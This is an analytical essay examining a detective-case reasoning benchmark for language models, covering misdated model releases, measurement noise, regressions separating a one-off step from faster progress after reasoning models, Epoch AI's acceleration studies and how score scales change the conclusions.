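For example, o1 came out on 17 December 2024 and scored 1.66, and o3 came out 120 days later and scored 2.04. Halfway between them, on 15 February 2025, the first method has no data point, daily max gives 1.66 and daily interpolation gives 1.85. No model available that day scored 1.85, so the interpolated figure is better read as an estimate of how far developers had progressed.

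The daily methods give a score for each of the 394 days from GPT-4o's release to o3-pro's, but only four of those scores are measurements of frontier models. A standard error that treated the days as independent observations would be far too small.

Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held in all four versions. The Watson & Holmes slopes vary more, from 0.62 to 0.99, partly because they are based on so few models. A researcher with a small dataset should probably publish at least two versions.

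### Checking the dates and labels

Several of the dates in the Watson & Holmes table don't match Epoch AI's. The main ones are:

| Model | Study's date | Epoch AI's date | Score | Effect of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 12 Sept 2024 | 17 Dec 2024 | 1.66 | Reasoning models seem to start earlier and improve more slowly |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Oct 2024 | 26 Dec 2024 | 1.17 | With its label corrected, completion models seem to improve slightly faster |
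| o3-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 | 0.62 | A line through all releases is flatter |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2025 | 1.45 | Completion models seem to improve slightly more slowly |

The study also dates GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano a month late, and Llama 4 Maverick a day early. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4.1 launched in the API (the interface that developers use) in April and reached ChatGPT on 14 May, which explains the study's late date. The extra month lowers the rate of gain between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 0.38 to 0.35 points a year. The o3-mini date is two and a half months late, and because that model scored very low, the error cuts the slope for all releases from 0.65 to 0.59. It doesn't affect a frontier chart, because o3-mini never set a record.

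The error in o1's date matters most. The date used, 12 September 2024, is the release date of o1-preview, an earlier and weaker model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 28 July 2025 as the day o1-preview was removed from the API, before GPT-5 came out, so the study probably tested the o1 model released in December 2024. The score rose by 0.38 from o1 to o3, which is 0.64 points a year if o1 is dated to September and 1.16 if it is dated to December.

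The study misdates DeepSeek-V3 and also mislabels it as a reasoning model. Its score of 1.17 is far below those of the other large reasoning models and comes near the start of the series, so including it makes reasoning models seem to improve faster. It also lowers their average, which makes their lead over completion models look smaller.

These two errors nearly cancel. With the study's dates and labels, a line through the large reasoning models rises by 0.66 points a year. Reclassifying DeepSeek-V3 as a completion model lowers the slope to 0.42, and also correcting o1's date raises it to 0.68.

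The errors may also explain why the abstract describes a rise from the lower quartile of the human group over nine months of 2025. The last model on the list, GPT-5, came out on 7 August, just over seven months into the year. On either of its dates, o1 was already available when 2025 began, and it scored at the 77th percentile, so the best available model rose during 2025 from the 77th percentile to the 99th. The lower quartile fits the completion models of the time, GPT-4o (15th) and DeepSeek-V3 (21st). DeepSeek-V3's listed date is a little over nine months before GPT-5's release, so the nine-month figure could have come from there, although this is only a guess. With the correct date, the gap is just over seven months.

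#### One name, several versions

Some models have more than one defensible release date. The study's date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 June 2025, matches the date Google gives for the stable version, but Epoch AI lists three earlier versions, from 31 March, 6 May and 5 June. Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.80) doesn't count as a frontier release with the June date, but it would with the March date, because it would have beaten o1 two weeks before o3 came out.

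GPT-4o has a similar problem. The study dates it to 13 May 2024, but "gpt-4o" is an alias, a name that a developer can switch from one version to another. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user lists the alias as pointing to the August 2024 version. If the study used the alias, it probably tested a model almost three months newer than its date suggests, which would make progress since then look slower than it was. The May and August versions score almost the same on the ECI (128.8 and 129.1), so the study's score is probably fair for either.

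The safest rule is to record the exact version tested and date it to the first day the public could use it through any channel. The study's date for Mistral 7B also breaks this rule, because the study tested version 0.3 but used Epoch AI's date for version 0.1.

Labeling models as reasoning or non-reasoning also needs a written rule, and a rule borrowed from another dataset can mislabel some models. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. This rule would wrongly label GPT-4.1 as a reasoning model. The error doesn't matter on the ECI, where GPT-4.1 was never close to the record, but it would matter on Watson & Holmes, where GPT-4.1 is the best completion model.

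### Settings that change a score without a new release

The same model can get different scores depending on how the researcher runs it. Higher reasoning effort helped o3 no more than it helped GPT-5, with o3 scoring 2.04 at its ordinary setting and 2.02 at high effort. The last frontier gain in the study, from o3 to o3-pro (2.14), is less clear. OpenAI says o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 and thinks for longer, so the gain came from more computation on each answer. But chance alone could produce a gain of about that size (0.10) between two single runs.

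Leelawat and Griffin label Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 as reasoning models but don't say whether extended thinking was on. All three can answer with or without it. If it was off, they were in effect completion models, and their scores of 1.48, 1.45 and 1.66 understate what they can do. Sonnet 4's score is the same as GPT-4.1's, which is consistent with thinking being off but doesn't prove it.

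Defaults can also change after release. In January 2026 OpenAI cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT, lowered the Extended setting by accident, and restored that setting on 4 February. Anyone who tested the model through ChatGPT at that setting in January and again in late February would have seen a change with no new release. Testing through the API with an explicit effort level avoids this problem, but models in the API can change too. In February OpenAI also updated GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API.

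#### How many runs

The run-to-run standard deviation of 0.08 is a better guide for comparing models on the same 37 questions than the ±0.17 for a single run, which also includes variation from the choice of questions.

The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a gap of less than about 0.22 could easily be noise. Averaging five runs of each model lowers this threshold to about 0.10.

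Single runs also bias a frontier chart upwards, because the rule picks out lucky results. If five equally good models each had one run, the highest of the five scores would on average be 0.09 above their true level. Rerunning any model that sets a record, and plotting the average of only the new runs, corrects this bias.

#### Cost

GPT-5, released in August 2025, came within 0.04 points of o3-pro at one-eighth of the cost, 58 days after o3-pro's release in June. A chart of scores alone would show no progress between the two. Leelawat and Griffin also plot score against the logarithm of cost. The trend is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same number of points. They name GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash as good value because these models score well above the line.

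One way to combine cost with time is to plot the best score available below a fixed price for a full run. Small models belong on this chart because they may have the best score at a low price. Developers change their prices, so the chart should use the price on the day of the test.

### Adding new models later

Epoch AI's table lists seven models that have set ECI records since GPT-5, from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Adding them to the Watson & Holmes series requires keeping everything except the model the same.

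The researcher should keep the human scores so that every model, old or new, gets its percentile from the same people. If more people take the test, the researcher should recompute all the percentiles. New cases need human scores too. If the original students aren't available, their replacements should also do a few of the old cases, so the researcher can see whether the two groups are equally good.

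The cases have to stay unseen, and the grader has to stay the same version. The Watson & Holmes grader is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI plans to remove from its API on 14 January 2027. After that, adding a model will require regrading all the saved answers with a new grader.

Finally, the researcher should rerun some old models next to the new ones. If their scores have moved, something other than the models has changed. This too is getting harder. Besides the OpenAI pages, the dates below come from Anthropic and from Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice to users of an automation service:

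| Date of removal from the developer's API | Models in the study |
| --- | --- |
| 19 February 2026 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 15 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 |
| 23 October 2026 | o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, o3, o3-pro |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini, later versions of GPT-4o |

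By mid-January 2027, 16 of the 22 models will no longer be available through their developers' standard APIs, including every model that scored above 1.80. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Otherwise, the models that anyone can keep rerunning are those with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V3, the two Llama 4 models and Mistral 7B. The best of them scored 1.17, so rerunning them can reveal a change in grading at the lower end of the scale but not near the top. A new series should include at least one strong open-weight model from the start, and the researcher should keep a copy of it.

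## Separating steady gains from a step

Leelawat and Griffin drew trend lines on a chart of scores against release dates, but they don't report a fitted equation, a slope or the size of the step behind their half-and-half claim. In a reconstruction from their published scores, the step accounts for between about 30% and 60% of the rise, depending on when it is measured, which models are included and which scale the scores are on.

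### A regression with four terms

The standard way to separate a steady gain from a step is a regression on release date and type of model:

score = a + b × time + c × reasoning + d × time × reasoning

Time is in years from a chosen date. "Reasoning" is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for a completion model, so the last two terms are zero for completion models. The equation therefore describes two straight lines, one for each kind of model.

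- a is the score of a typical completion model at time zero.
- b is the number of points that completion models gain per year, which is the steady gain.
- c is the gap between the two lines at time zero, which is the step.
- d is the number of extra points per year that reasoning models gain, which is the change of slope.

If c is 0.5 and d is zero, reasoning models start 0.5 points ahead of completion models and stay 0.5 ahead. If c is zero and d is 0.5, the two kinds start level, and reasoning models are 0.5 ahead after a year. Comparing one model of each kind after a year would therefore show the same gap in both cases. Telling a step from a change in slope requires models of each kind from at least two release dates, preferably spread over a year or more.

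A step raises the level once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead for as long as it lasts.

### The split on five OpenAI models

OpenAI's main models are a reasonable place to start because they come from one developer and include both kinds. The dates are corrected.

| Model | Kind | Release date | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Completion | 13 May 2024 | 1.10 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 17 December 2024 | 1.66 |
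| GPT-4.1 | Completion | 14 April 2025 | 1.45 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 16 April 2025 | 2.04 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 7 August 2025 | 2.10 |

The total rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is 1.00, so each part of the split is also a share of the total.

The simplest method compares GPT-4.1 and o3, which came out two days apart in April 2025. o3 scored 0.59 higher, and almost none of that can be steady gain because so little time had passed. The remaining 0.41 of the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 consists of 0.35 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and 0.06 between o3 and GPT-5. By this method, the step is 59% of the rise.

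But by April 2025, reasoning models had been improving for several months, so a comparison at that date counts those improvements as part of the step. The alternative is to measure the step when o1 came out. Completion models gained 0.35 points in the 336 days between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, or 0.38 points a year. At that rate, a completion model released the same day as o1 would have scored about 1.33. o1 scored 1.66, so the step is 0.33.

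After that, reasoning models went from 1.66 to 2.10 in 233 days, or 0.69 points a year. The whole rise then splits into three parts:

- a step of 0.33 in December 2024
- 0.47 of steady gain, which is 0.38 a year over the 451 days from GPT-4o to GPT-5
- 0.20 from the faster rate after o1, which is the extra 0.31 a year over 233 days

The 0.59 measured in April consists of the 0.33 step, 0.10 from four months at the faster rate, and the 0.15 by which o3 lies above the straight line from o1 to GPT-5. A least-squares fit that includes o3 gives the same two yearly rates and a slightly larger step of 0.38.

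#### The choice of time zero

When d isn't zero, the two lines aren't parallel, so c depends on the date that counts as time zero. These are the values of c for the same two lines:

| Time zero | c |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's release, May 2024 | 0.15 |
| o1's release, December 2024 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1's and o3's release, April 2025 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5's release, August 2025 | 0.53 |

Entering dates as calendar years puts time zero at the year 0 and gives a c of roughly −625, but the lines and their predictions stay the same. The sensible time zero is the release of the first reasoning model in the data, and the report should give that date next to c.

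#### How the claim of "half" could have arisen

Dating o1 to September 2024, as the study does, nearly reproduces the claim. With that date and the study's late date for GPT-4.1, the step is 0.44, the steady gain is 0.43, and the faster rate adds 0.13. Moving o1 to December makes the step smaller, because completion models had three more months to catch up. It also makes reasoning models' later progress appear faster.

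The claim of "around half" also holds up fairly well if the two lines are forced to be parallel (d = 0). A parallel fit to the study's 12 large models, from all developers and with corrected dates and labels, gives a step of 0.50 and a steady gain of 0.32 a year, or 0.40 over the same 451 days. However, the fit assumes that reasoning models improve no faster than completion models did.

But the claim doesn't fit the period it describes. o1 was already at the 77th percentile before 2025 began, so the step in the best available score happened in 2024. That score's entire rise during 2025, from o1's 1.66 to o3-pro's 2.14, came from reasoning models improving on earlier reasoning models.

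#### How much five models can show

The evidence is stronger for the step than for the change of slope. The December step is 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.09 from run-to-run variation alone and a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.51. The estimated change of slope is 0.31 a year, with a standard error of 0.17 and a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.64. Among these five models, the reasoning models may therefore have improved no faster than the completion models.

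Adding the other large models doesn't help. A fit to all 12 models, with a separate slope for each type, shows completion models gaining 0.14 a year and reasoning models 0.68, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.58. Models from different developers vary too much around any line. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came out little more than a week before GPT-4.1 but scored 0.99, while GPT-4.1 scored 1.45.

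Part of the measured step may also come from the standard prompt, since the discussion prompt cut GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 by about a third.

### Epoch AI's test of acceleration

Deciding between a step and a change of slope takes more models over a longer period. Epoch AI had both when it published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* in April 2026. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
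- the 50% time horizon from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and MathArena
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no external tools

The time horizon went in as a logarithm, because it grows roughly exponentially and its logarithm is closer to a straight line.

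Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which is equivalent to the four-term regression above. A third was a single line that could bend once. The other five curve upwards: a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

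A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked its predictions for later ones. It then added the next model, refitted every curve and repeated the check until the data ran out. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. To test the ranking's stability, it dropped single observations or 10% blocks of the data and counted how often another curve ranked above the original best one. It describes this last step as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

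On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress sped up relative to a single straight line fitted to the data from 2023 onwards. Across all three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. On any one measure, however, several upward-curving alternatives also predicted well, so the study is stronger evidence that progress accelerated than that it followed two straight lines.

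Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which are five attempts and no tools. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Both explanations are plausible, and the data can't distinguish between them.

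### The size of the jump on the ECI

Epoch AI updated the ECI part in September 2026, with 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models that set records. The reasoning frontier has advanced by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning frontier by 6.

The published trend lines also show a jump of about 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6.

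The faster rate added nearly 8 extra points a year, so within about seven months it had contributed as much as the jump. By June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the data, the reasoning line had reached 162.0, 29.3 points above where the non-reasoning line stood in September 2024. The old rate accounts for 11.1 of those points, the jump for 4.7 and the increase in the rate for 13.5.

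Watson & Holmes ends with GPT-5, less than eight months after o1's release. A step looks large in a series that ends so soon after it. If the benchmark had continued into 2026 without scores reaching its ceiling, the step would probably have made up a smaller share of the total gain there too.

The ECI can also be used to check how misleading an estimate from five models can be. The OpenAI models in the table above have ECI scores of 128.8 (GPT-4o), 142.7 (o1), 137.5 (GPT-4.1), 147.1 (o3) and 150.0 (GPT-5). The same calculation on these scores gives gains of 9.5 points a year for completion models and 11.5 for reasoning models, compared with 6 and 14 in the full data. The five-model estimate therefore shows the step but misses most of the change in slope. The Watson & Holmes estimate of d could be just as far off, in either direction.

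#### A cleaner comparison

The trend lines compare different models from different companies. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is closer to an experiment, because R1 is V3 with further training. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI (90% interval 128.6 to 135.6), and R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7 (137.3 to 140.8). The 6.6-point gap is close to the 7.5 points between Epoch AI's two lines on R1's release date. This is good evidence that most of the gap between the lines comes from what developers do to turn a completion model into a reasoning model, rather than from better base models.

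Leelawat and Griffin tested V3 but not R1. The weights of both models are public, so anyone with the case texts could run each model five times and measure the gap with a standard error of about 0.05. That would estimate the step on detective cases more cheaply and convincingly than any line fitted to the existing scores.

### Did the trend change before reasoning models existed?

An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated the date of the change from the data. It fitted two connected line segments to 17 record-setting ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before the release of o1-preview.

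The bent line scored better than a straight one on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. The evidence for some change is therefore fairly strong, but its date is uncertain because the interval covers 17 months. The same analysis puts the bend in METR's time horizons in October 2024, just after reasoning models appeared.

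If reasoning models caused the acceleration, an April 2024 date seems hard to explain, because the first one came out that September. Part of the explanation is that the two segments have to meet, so this type of fit cannot represent a jump. When the data contain a jump followed by a steeper line, the fit bends before the jump. In the September 2026 update, the reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A jump in September 2024 would therefore produce a bend at around spring 2024.

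That doesn't fully answer the objection, because progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too. The record ECI score hardly moved between March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126.2, and February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5. GPT-4.5 then scored 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of 11 points in a year. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one, and the fast one was not far short of the 14 points a year that reasoning models gained.

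The flat year may be partly due to uncertainty in GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score is near the bottom of that range, progress was much smoother. Even so, 6 points a year is not a reliable estimate of how fast completion models would have kept improving. The jump looks real to me, mainly because of the DeepSeek pair. The claim that reasoning models more than doubled the rate of progress is less certain, because some of the speed-up may have begun without them.

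### Several changes at once

Even a precise date for a break doesn't establish its cause. Epoch AI lists three changes that happened within the same few months: developers used more computation for each answer, they relied more on reinforcement learning after pre-training, and models began to write out long reasoning before answering. It warns that the division between "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" models is therefore not perfectly clean. Reinforcement learning could also have improved models that don't reason at length, which would help explain the year in which non-reasoning models improved quickly.

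Tillman (2026) combines all three changes into one explanation. He thinks the speed-up probably came from spending more computation on each answer, chiefly through long chains of reasoning that models learn by reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the timing, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Some newer models can run with reasoning switched off, which allows a partial test. The difference between the two settings measures how much the model gains from working through a problem before it answers, but not what reinforcement learning contributed, since the model has had that training in both settings. Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with V3 can't separate the two effects, because the models differ in both training and computation. Running the same test on a model with reasoning on, the same model with reasoning off, and a base model from before the reinforcement learning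 would separate them reasonably well.

The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of task. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This makes reinforcement learning easier to use in those subjects, and developers have targeted them. Epoch AI says that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

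Detective cases are a useful test of whether the benefits of reasoning training extend to tasks whose answers a program can't verify. The step on Watson & Holmes suggests that they do. The slopes are too uncertain to show whether the faster rate of improvement extends to these tasks too.

### How the scale affects the answer

Steps and slopes are both differences between scores, so their size is only definite if one point represents the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Few ability scales meet this condition. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability does, and that the acceleration in 2024 could be an artefact that the ECI and METR's time horizons share.

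He argues that the ECI's mix of benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived from 2024 onwards, and he finds that they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older tests. If so, the index would rise faster when models reached the newer tests, even if the models were improving at the same rate as before. This argument is hard to refute with the ECI alone, but it doesn't apply to Watson & Holmes, where every model answered the same 37 questions and the step is still visible. However, a fixed set of questions distorts the results in a different way, because scores bunch up near the ceiling.

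#### Minutes on METR's scale

METR's scale has a different weakness. METR assumes that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 software tasks, letting the data determine the shape of this relationship. It found that the relationship is close to linear for most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 25 minutes are hardly more difficult for a model than tasks that take 3. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on the chart.

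Many models from just before and just after the switch fall in the flat stretch. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 has a horizon of 5 minutes, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o 9 minutes, and o1-preview 22 minutes. o1-preview's horizon is more than double GPT-4o's, but the underlying difference in ability may be small.

This doesn't much affect the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published chart almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected time horizons do. Under METR's straight-line assumption, its logarithms of time are in effect ability scores labelled in minutes. A bend in METR's chart is therefore a bend in estimated ability, and only the labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also say that they do not dispute the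 exponential growth the chart shows.

#### Adding or multiplying

Whether an improvement counts as a step or a change of slope also depends on the scale. Suppose completion models have time horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes in three successive years, and reasoning triples these to 30, 60 and 120. In minutes, the lead from reasoning grows from 20 to 40 to 80, which looks like a change of slope. On a logarithmic scale, the lead is a factor of three every year, which is a pure step.

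*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses this kind of multiplication to model METR's data. A model's time horizon is its base capability multiplied by one plus a reasoning boost, which is zero for models that don't reason. Both parts follow an S-shaped curve, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. In the paper's fit, base capability reaches the midpoint of its curve on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models, and the reasoning boost reaches its midpoint on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential because gains from reasoning offset the slowdown in base capability.

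The idea is plausible, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data can confirm little. They had only 15 record-setting models, they measured the fit on the same models they had used to make it, and their version has more parameters than METR's. Among their alternatives, a single S-curve with no separate term for reasoning has the smallest error (27, compared with 204 for the two-part model). The comparison is unfair to the two-part model because they fitted the S-curve by minimising this error, but it still means that the data do not require a split.

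The next result was also a problem for the single S-curve. The curve's midpoint is in June 2025, and the last model in the data is GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 162 minutes. Five days after that model came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which METR estimated at 289 minutes, although with an interval from 109 to 1,225.

#### Three scales for Watson & Holmes

This table shows the effect of the scale by repeating the December 2024 split for the five OpenAI models on three scales: the overall score, the published human percentiles, and the logarithm of the ratio of the score to the points remaining below a ceiling of 2.45. Each row gives shares of the total rise on that scale, rounded to whole numbers.

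| Scale | Step | Steady gain at the old rate | Change of slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| Human percentile | 45% | 61% | −6% |
| Logarithm of achieved over available | 29% | 39% | 33% |

In percentiles, progress seems to slow after the step, from 41 points a year for completion models to 33 for reasoning models, because models near the top of the human group have few percentile points left to gain. On the logarithmic scale, which stretches the region near the ceiling, reasoning models improved 2.6 times as fast as completion models, or 2.3 times if the ceiling is 2.60. On the plain score, they improved 1.8 times as fast.

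The percentile scale is the worst choice for separating steady gains from a step, because the shape of the human distribution affects the models' apparent rate of progress. The plain score needs the fewest assumptions, so it is the best one to report first, with the logarithmic score next to it as a check. The step is positive on all three scales, but the share of the rise attributed to the change of slope ranges from a third to slightly below zero.

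## Deciding what a high percentile shows

GPT-5's 98th-percentile rank summarizes its performance on 37 questions. The rank would reflect a single ability if GPT-5 led the students by about the same margin on every kind of question. To check this, Leelawat and Griffin calculated the difference between a model's score and the average student's score on each question. They then regressed this difference on four features of the question: the word count of its case, and how much answering it depends on induction, deduction and abduction. Using the difference removes most of the effect of difficulty, because a hard question lowers both scores.

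### Longer cases

Only word count had a clear effect. Its coefficient was −0.42 for GPT-5 (interval −0.83 to −0.03) and −0.43 for GPT-4.1 (−0.78 to −0.06), so both models did worse relative to the students as cases got longer. The intervals are probably 90%, because the text describes the GPT-5 result as significant only at that level.

Leelawat and Griffin don't state the unit of the coefficient, which makes a big difference. GPT-5's average lead was 0.67 points. The table shows how the lead would change under three plausible units, using the published human curve and assuming that the students' scores don't vary with length:

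| Unit of the −0.42 | Lead at 1,900 words | Lead at 4,000 words | GPT-5's percentile at 4,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole range of lengths | 0.87 | 0.45 | 92 |
| 1,000 words | 1.09 | 0.21 | 75 |
| One standard deviation (600 words) | 1.37 | −0.10 | 38 |

The last row is unlikely, because it would put GPT-5 at about 2.80 on the shortest cases, well above the estimated ceiling of 2.45. The middle row is also slightly above the ceiling, at 2.52. The decline is therefore probably somewhat milder than in the middle row, but the 98th percentile could still be an average of near-perfect ranks on short cases and good ones on long cases.

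The two researchers take this as a reason to doubt claims that models can handle ever longer texts without getting worse, since even the longest case is far below the models' advertised limits. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because all the questions in a case share one word count, so the 37 questions contain at most eleven different lengths. With eight coefficients comparing a model with the students, we'd also expect about one to pass a 90% test by chance. Two did, but both comparisons use the same students' scores, so the second adds little confirmation.

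The test conditions could also explain the result. Longer cases probably have more locations, and the models had to start again at each location, while the students kept their notes. Both models faced this handicap, and length affected them almost equally (the difference was 0.01). Rerunning the test with notes, as suggested earlier, would also show how much of the decline comes from length itself.

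### Kinds of inference

The ratings for induction, deduction and abduction didn't predict GPT-5's overall lead. All three coefficients were within 0.06 of zero, but their intervals extend about 0.3 either way, so this test would probably miss a lead that grew or shrank by 0.2 points with each level of a rating. Leelawat and Griffin also looked for individual questions on which a model did unusually well or badly compared with the students, and found no significant outliers.

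The one difference appeared after the introduction to a case alone, when GPT-5's lead was 0.28 points larger for each extra level of induction (90% interval 0.08 to 0.52). The abstract describes this as an advantage at inductive reasoning when there is little evidence.

What a high percentile shows depends on what the ratings measure. GPT-5 Thinking, a version of the model with the advantage, supplied them. In the tutorial case, John Bont dies of injected strychnine, and GPT-5 Thinking rated the first question very high for abduction, high for deduction and medium for induction. According to its notes, it chose "medium" because the solver draws on general medical knowledge about strychnine. But knowing what a poison does is different from generalising from observations. If GPT-5 Thinking often counted background knowledge as induction, its induction ratings partly measure how much a question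 rewards such knowledge, and GPT-5 has surely read more toxicology than a computer science student.

The researchers describe GPT-5's best early answers as bold leaps from several slight clues, which sounds more like abduction than induction. The induction ratings at this stage also varied little (mean 1.1, standard deviation 0.5 on the 0 to 4 scale), so the result probably depends on a handful of questions. Two people could rate all 37 again in a few hours. Until someone does, "GPT-5 guesses better than students from thin evidence" is a safer claim than one about induction.

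### Correlations with other benchmarks

Another way to find out what the test measures is to check whether models that do well on it also do well elsewhere. Leelawat and Griffin compared it with four benchmarks, using only the models that had scores on all of them:

- ARC-AGI-1, in which a model infers the rule behind a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one: 0.73
- Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences between their answers: 0.70
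- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects: 0.65
- ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI-1: 0.64

A correlation of 0.73 means that the two sets of scores share about 53% of their variance (0.73 squared), and a correlation of 0.64 means they share about 41%. So the detective test, Watson & Holmes, overlaps with the others but isn't interchangeable with them. If a model is one standard deviation above average on ARC-AGI-1, our best guess is that it is about 0.7 standard deviations above average on Watson & Holmes, give or take roughly 1.4.

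The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper doesn't report how many models they cover. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.70 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.13 to 0.92. Some correlation is also bound to appear in any sample that mixes old and new models, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

The correlation between models' scores on two tests depends on the order and spacing of those scores and is calculated without human scores. Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40 on a test where the average person scores 80, and 70, 80 and 90 on a test where the average person scores 60. The correlation is 1, yet every model is below the human average on the first test and above it on the second. A model with a high percentile on Watson & Holmes may therefore have a low one on a test that correlates with it.

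Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found a similar pattern in 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report their models' performance. Scores on tests of the same type of reasoning generally rose and fell together, but they often dropped again when a harder test of that type came out. At least one model had scored above 80% on 27 of the benchmarks. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025.

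They conclude that apparent reasoning ability comes more from outside factors, such as a benchmark's design and earlier exposure to its questions, than from mastery of reasoning. This is possible, but people who write a new benchmark usually want it to be hard for current models, so we would expect low early scores even if the models' ability were real and general. The pattern does show that a score near the top of one test is a poor predictor of the score on the next, harder one.

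### Honkaku Bench

Honkaku Bench, from June 2026, is a harder test of this kind on detective stories. It uses 70 honkaku cases from a private college-level competition. Honkaku is a Japanese genre of murder mystery in which the reader has every clue and can, in principle, solve the case before the detective does. Experts checked that each case has only one solution, and none had appeared online when the models were tested. Many include a map or a floor plan, whereas Leelawat and Griffin dropped cases with visual clues.

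The main difference is in the marking. Each case has a points guide from the competition that covers the method, the motive, the key clues and the steps from evidence to conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 marks the full written argument against this guide. A case counts as solved if the argument earns at least 90% of the points. The scoreboard in Honkaku Bench's *Can an AI solve a murder?* gives these results:

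| Model | Average score | Cases solved, out of 70 | Cases with full marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7% | 24 (34.3%) | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 7 (10.0%) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.8% | 9 (12.9%) | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 7 (10.0%) | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 7 (10.0%) | 3 |

The 95% interval for the share of cases solved is about 24% to 46% for Fable 5 and 5% to 19% for a model that solved seven cases. So Fable 5 does lead, but the results don't distinguish the other four models from one another.

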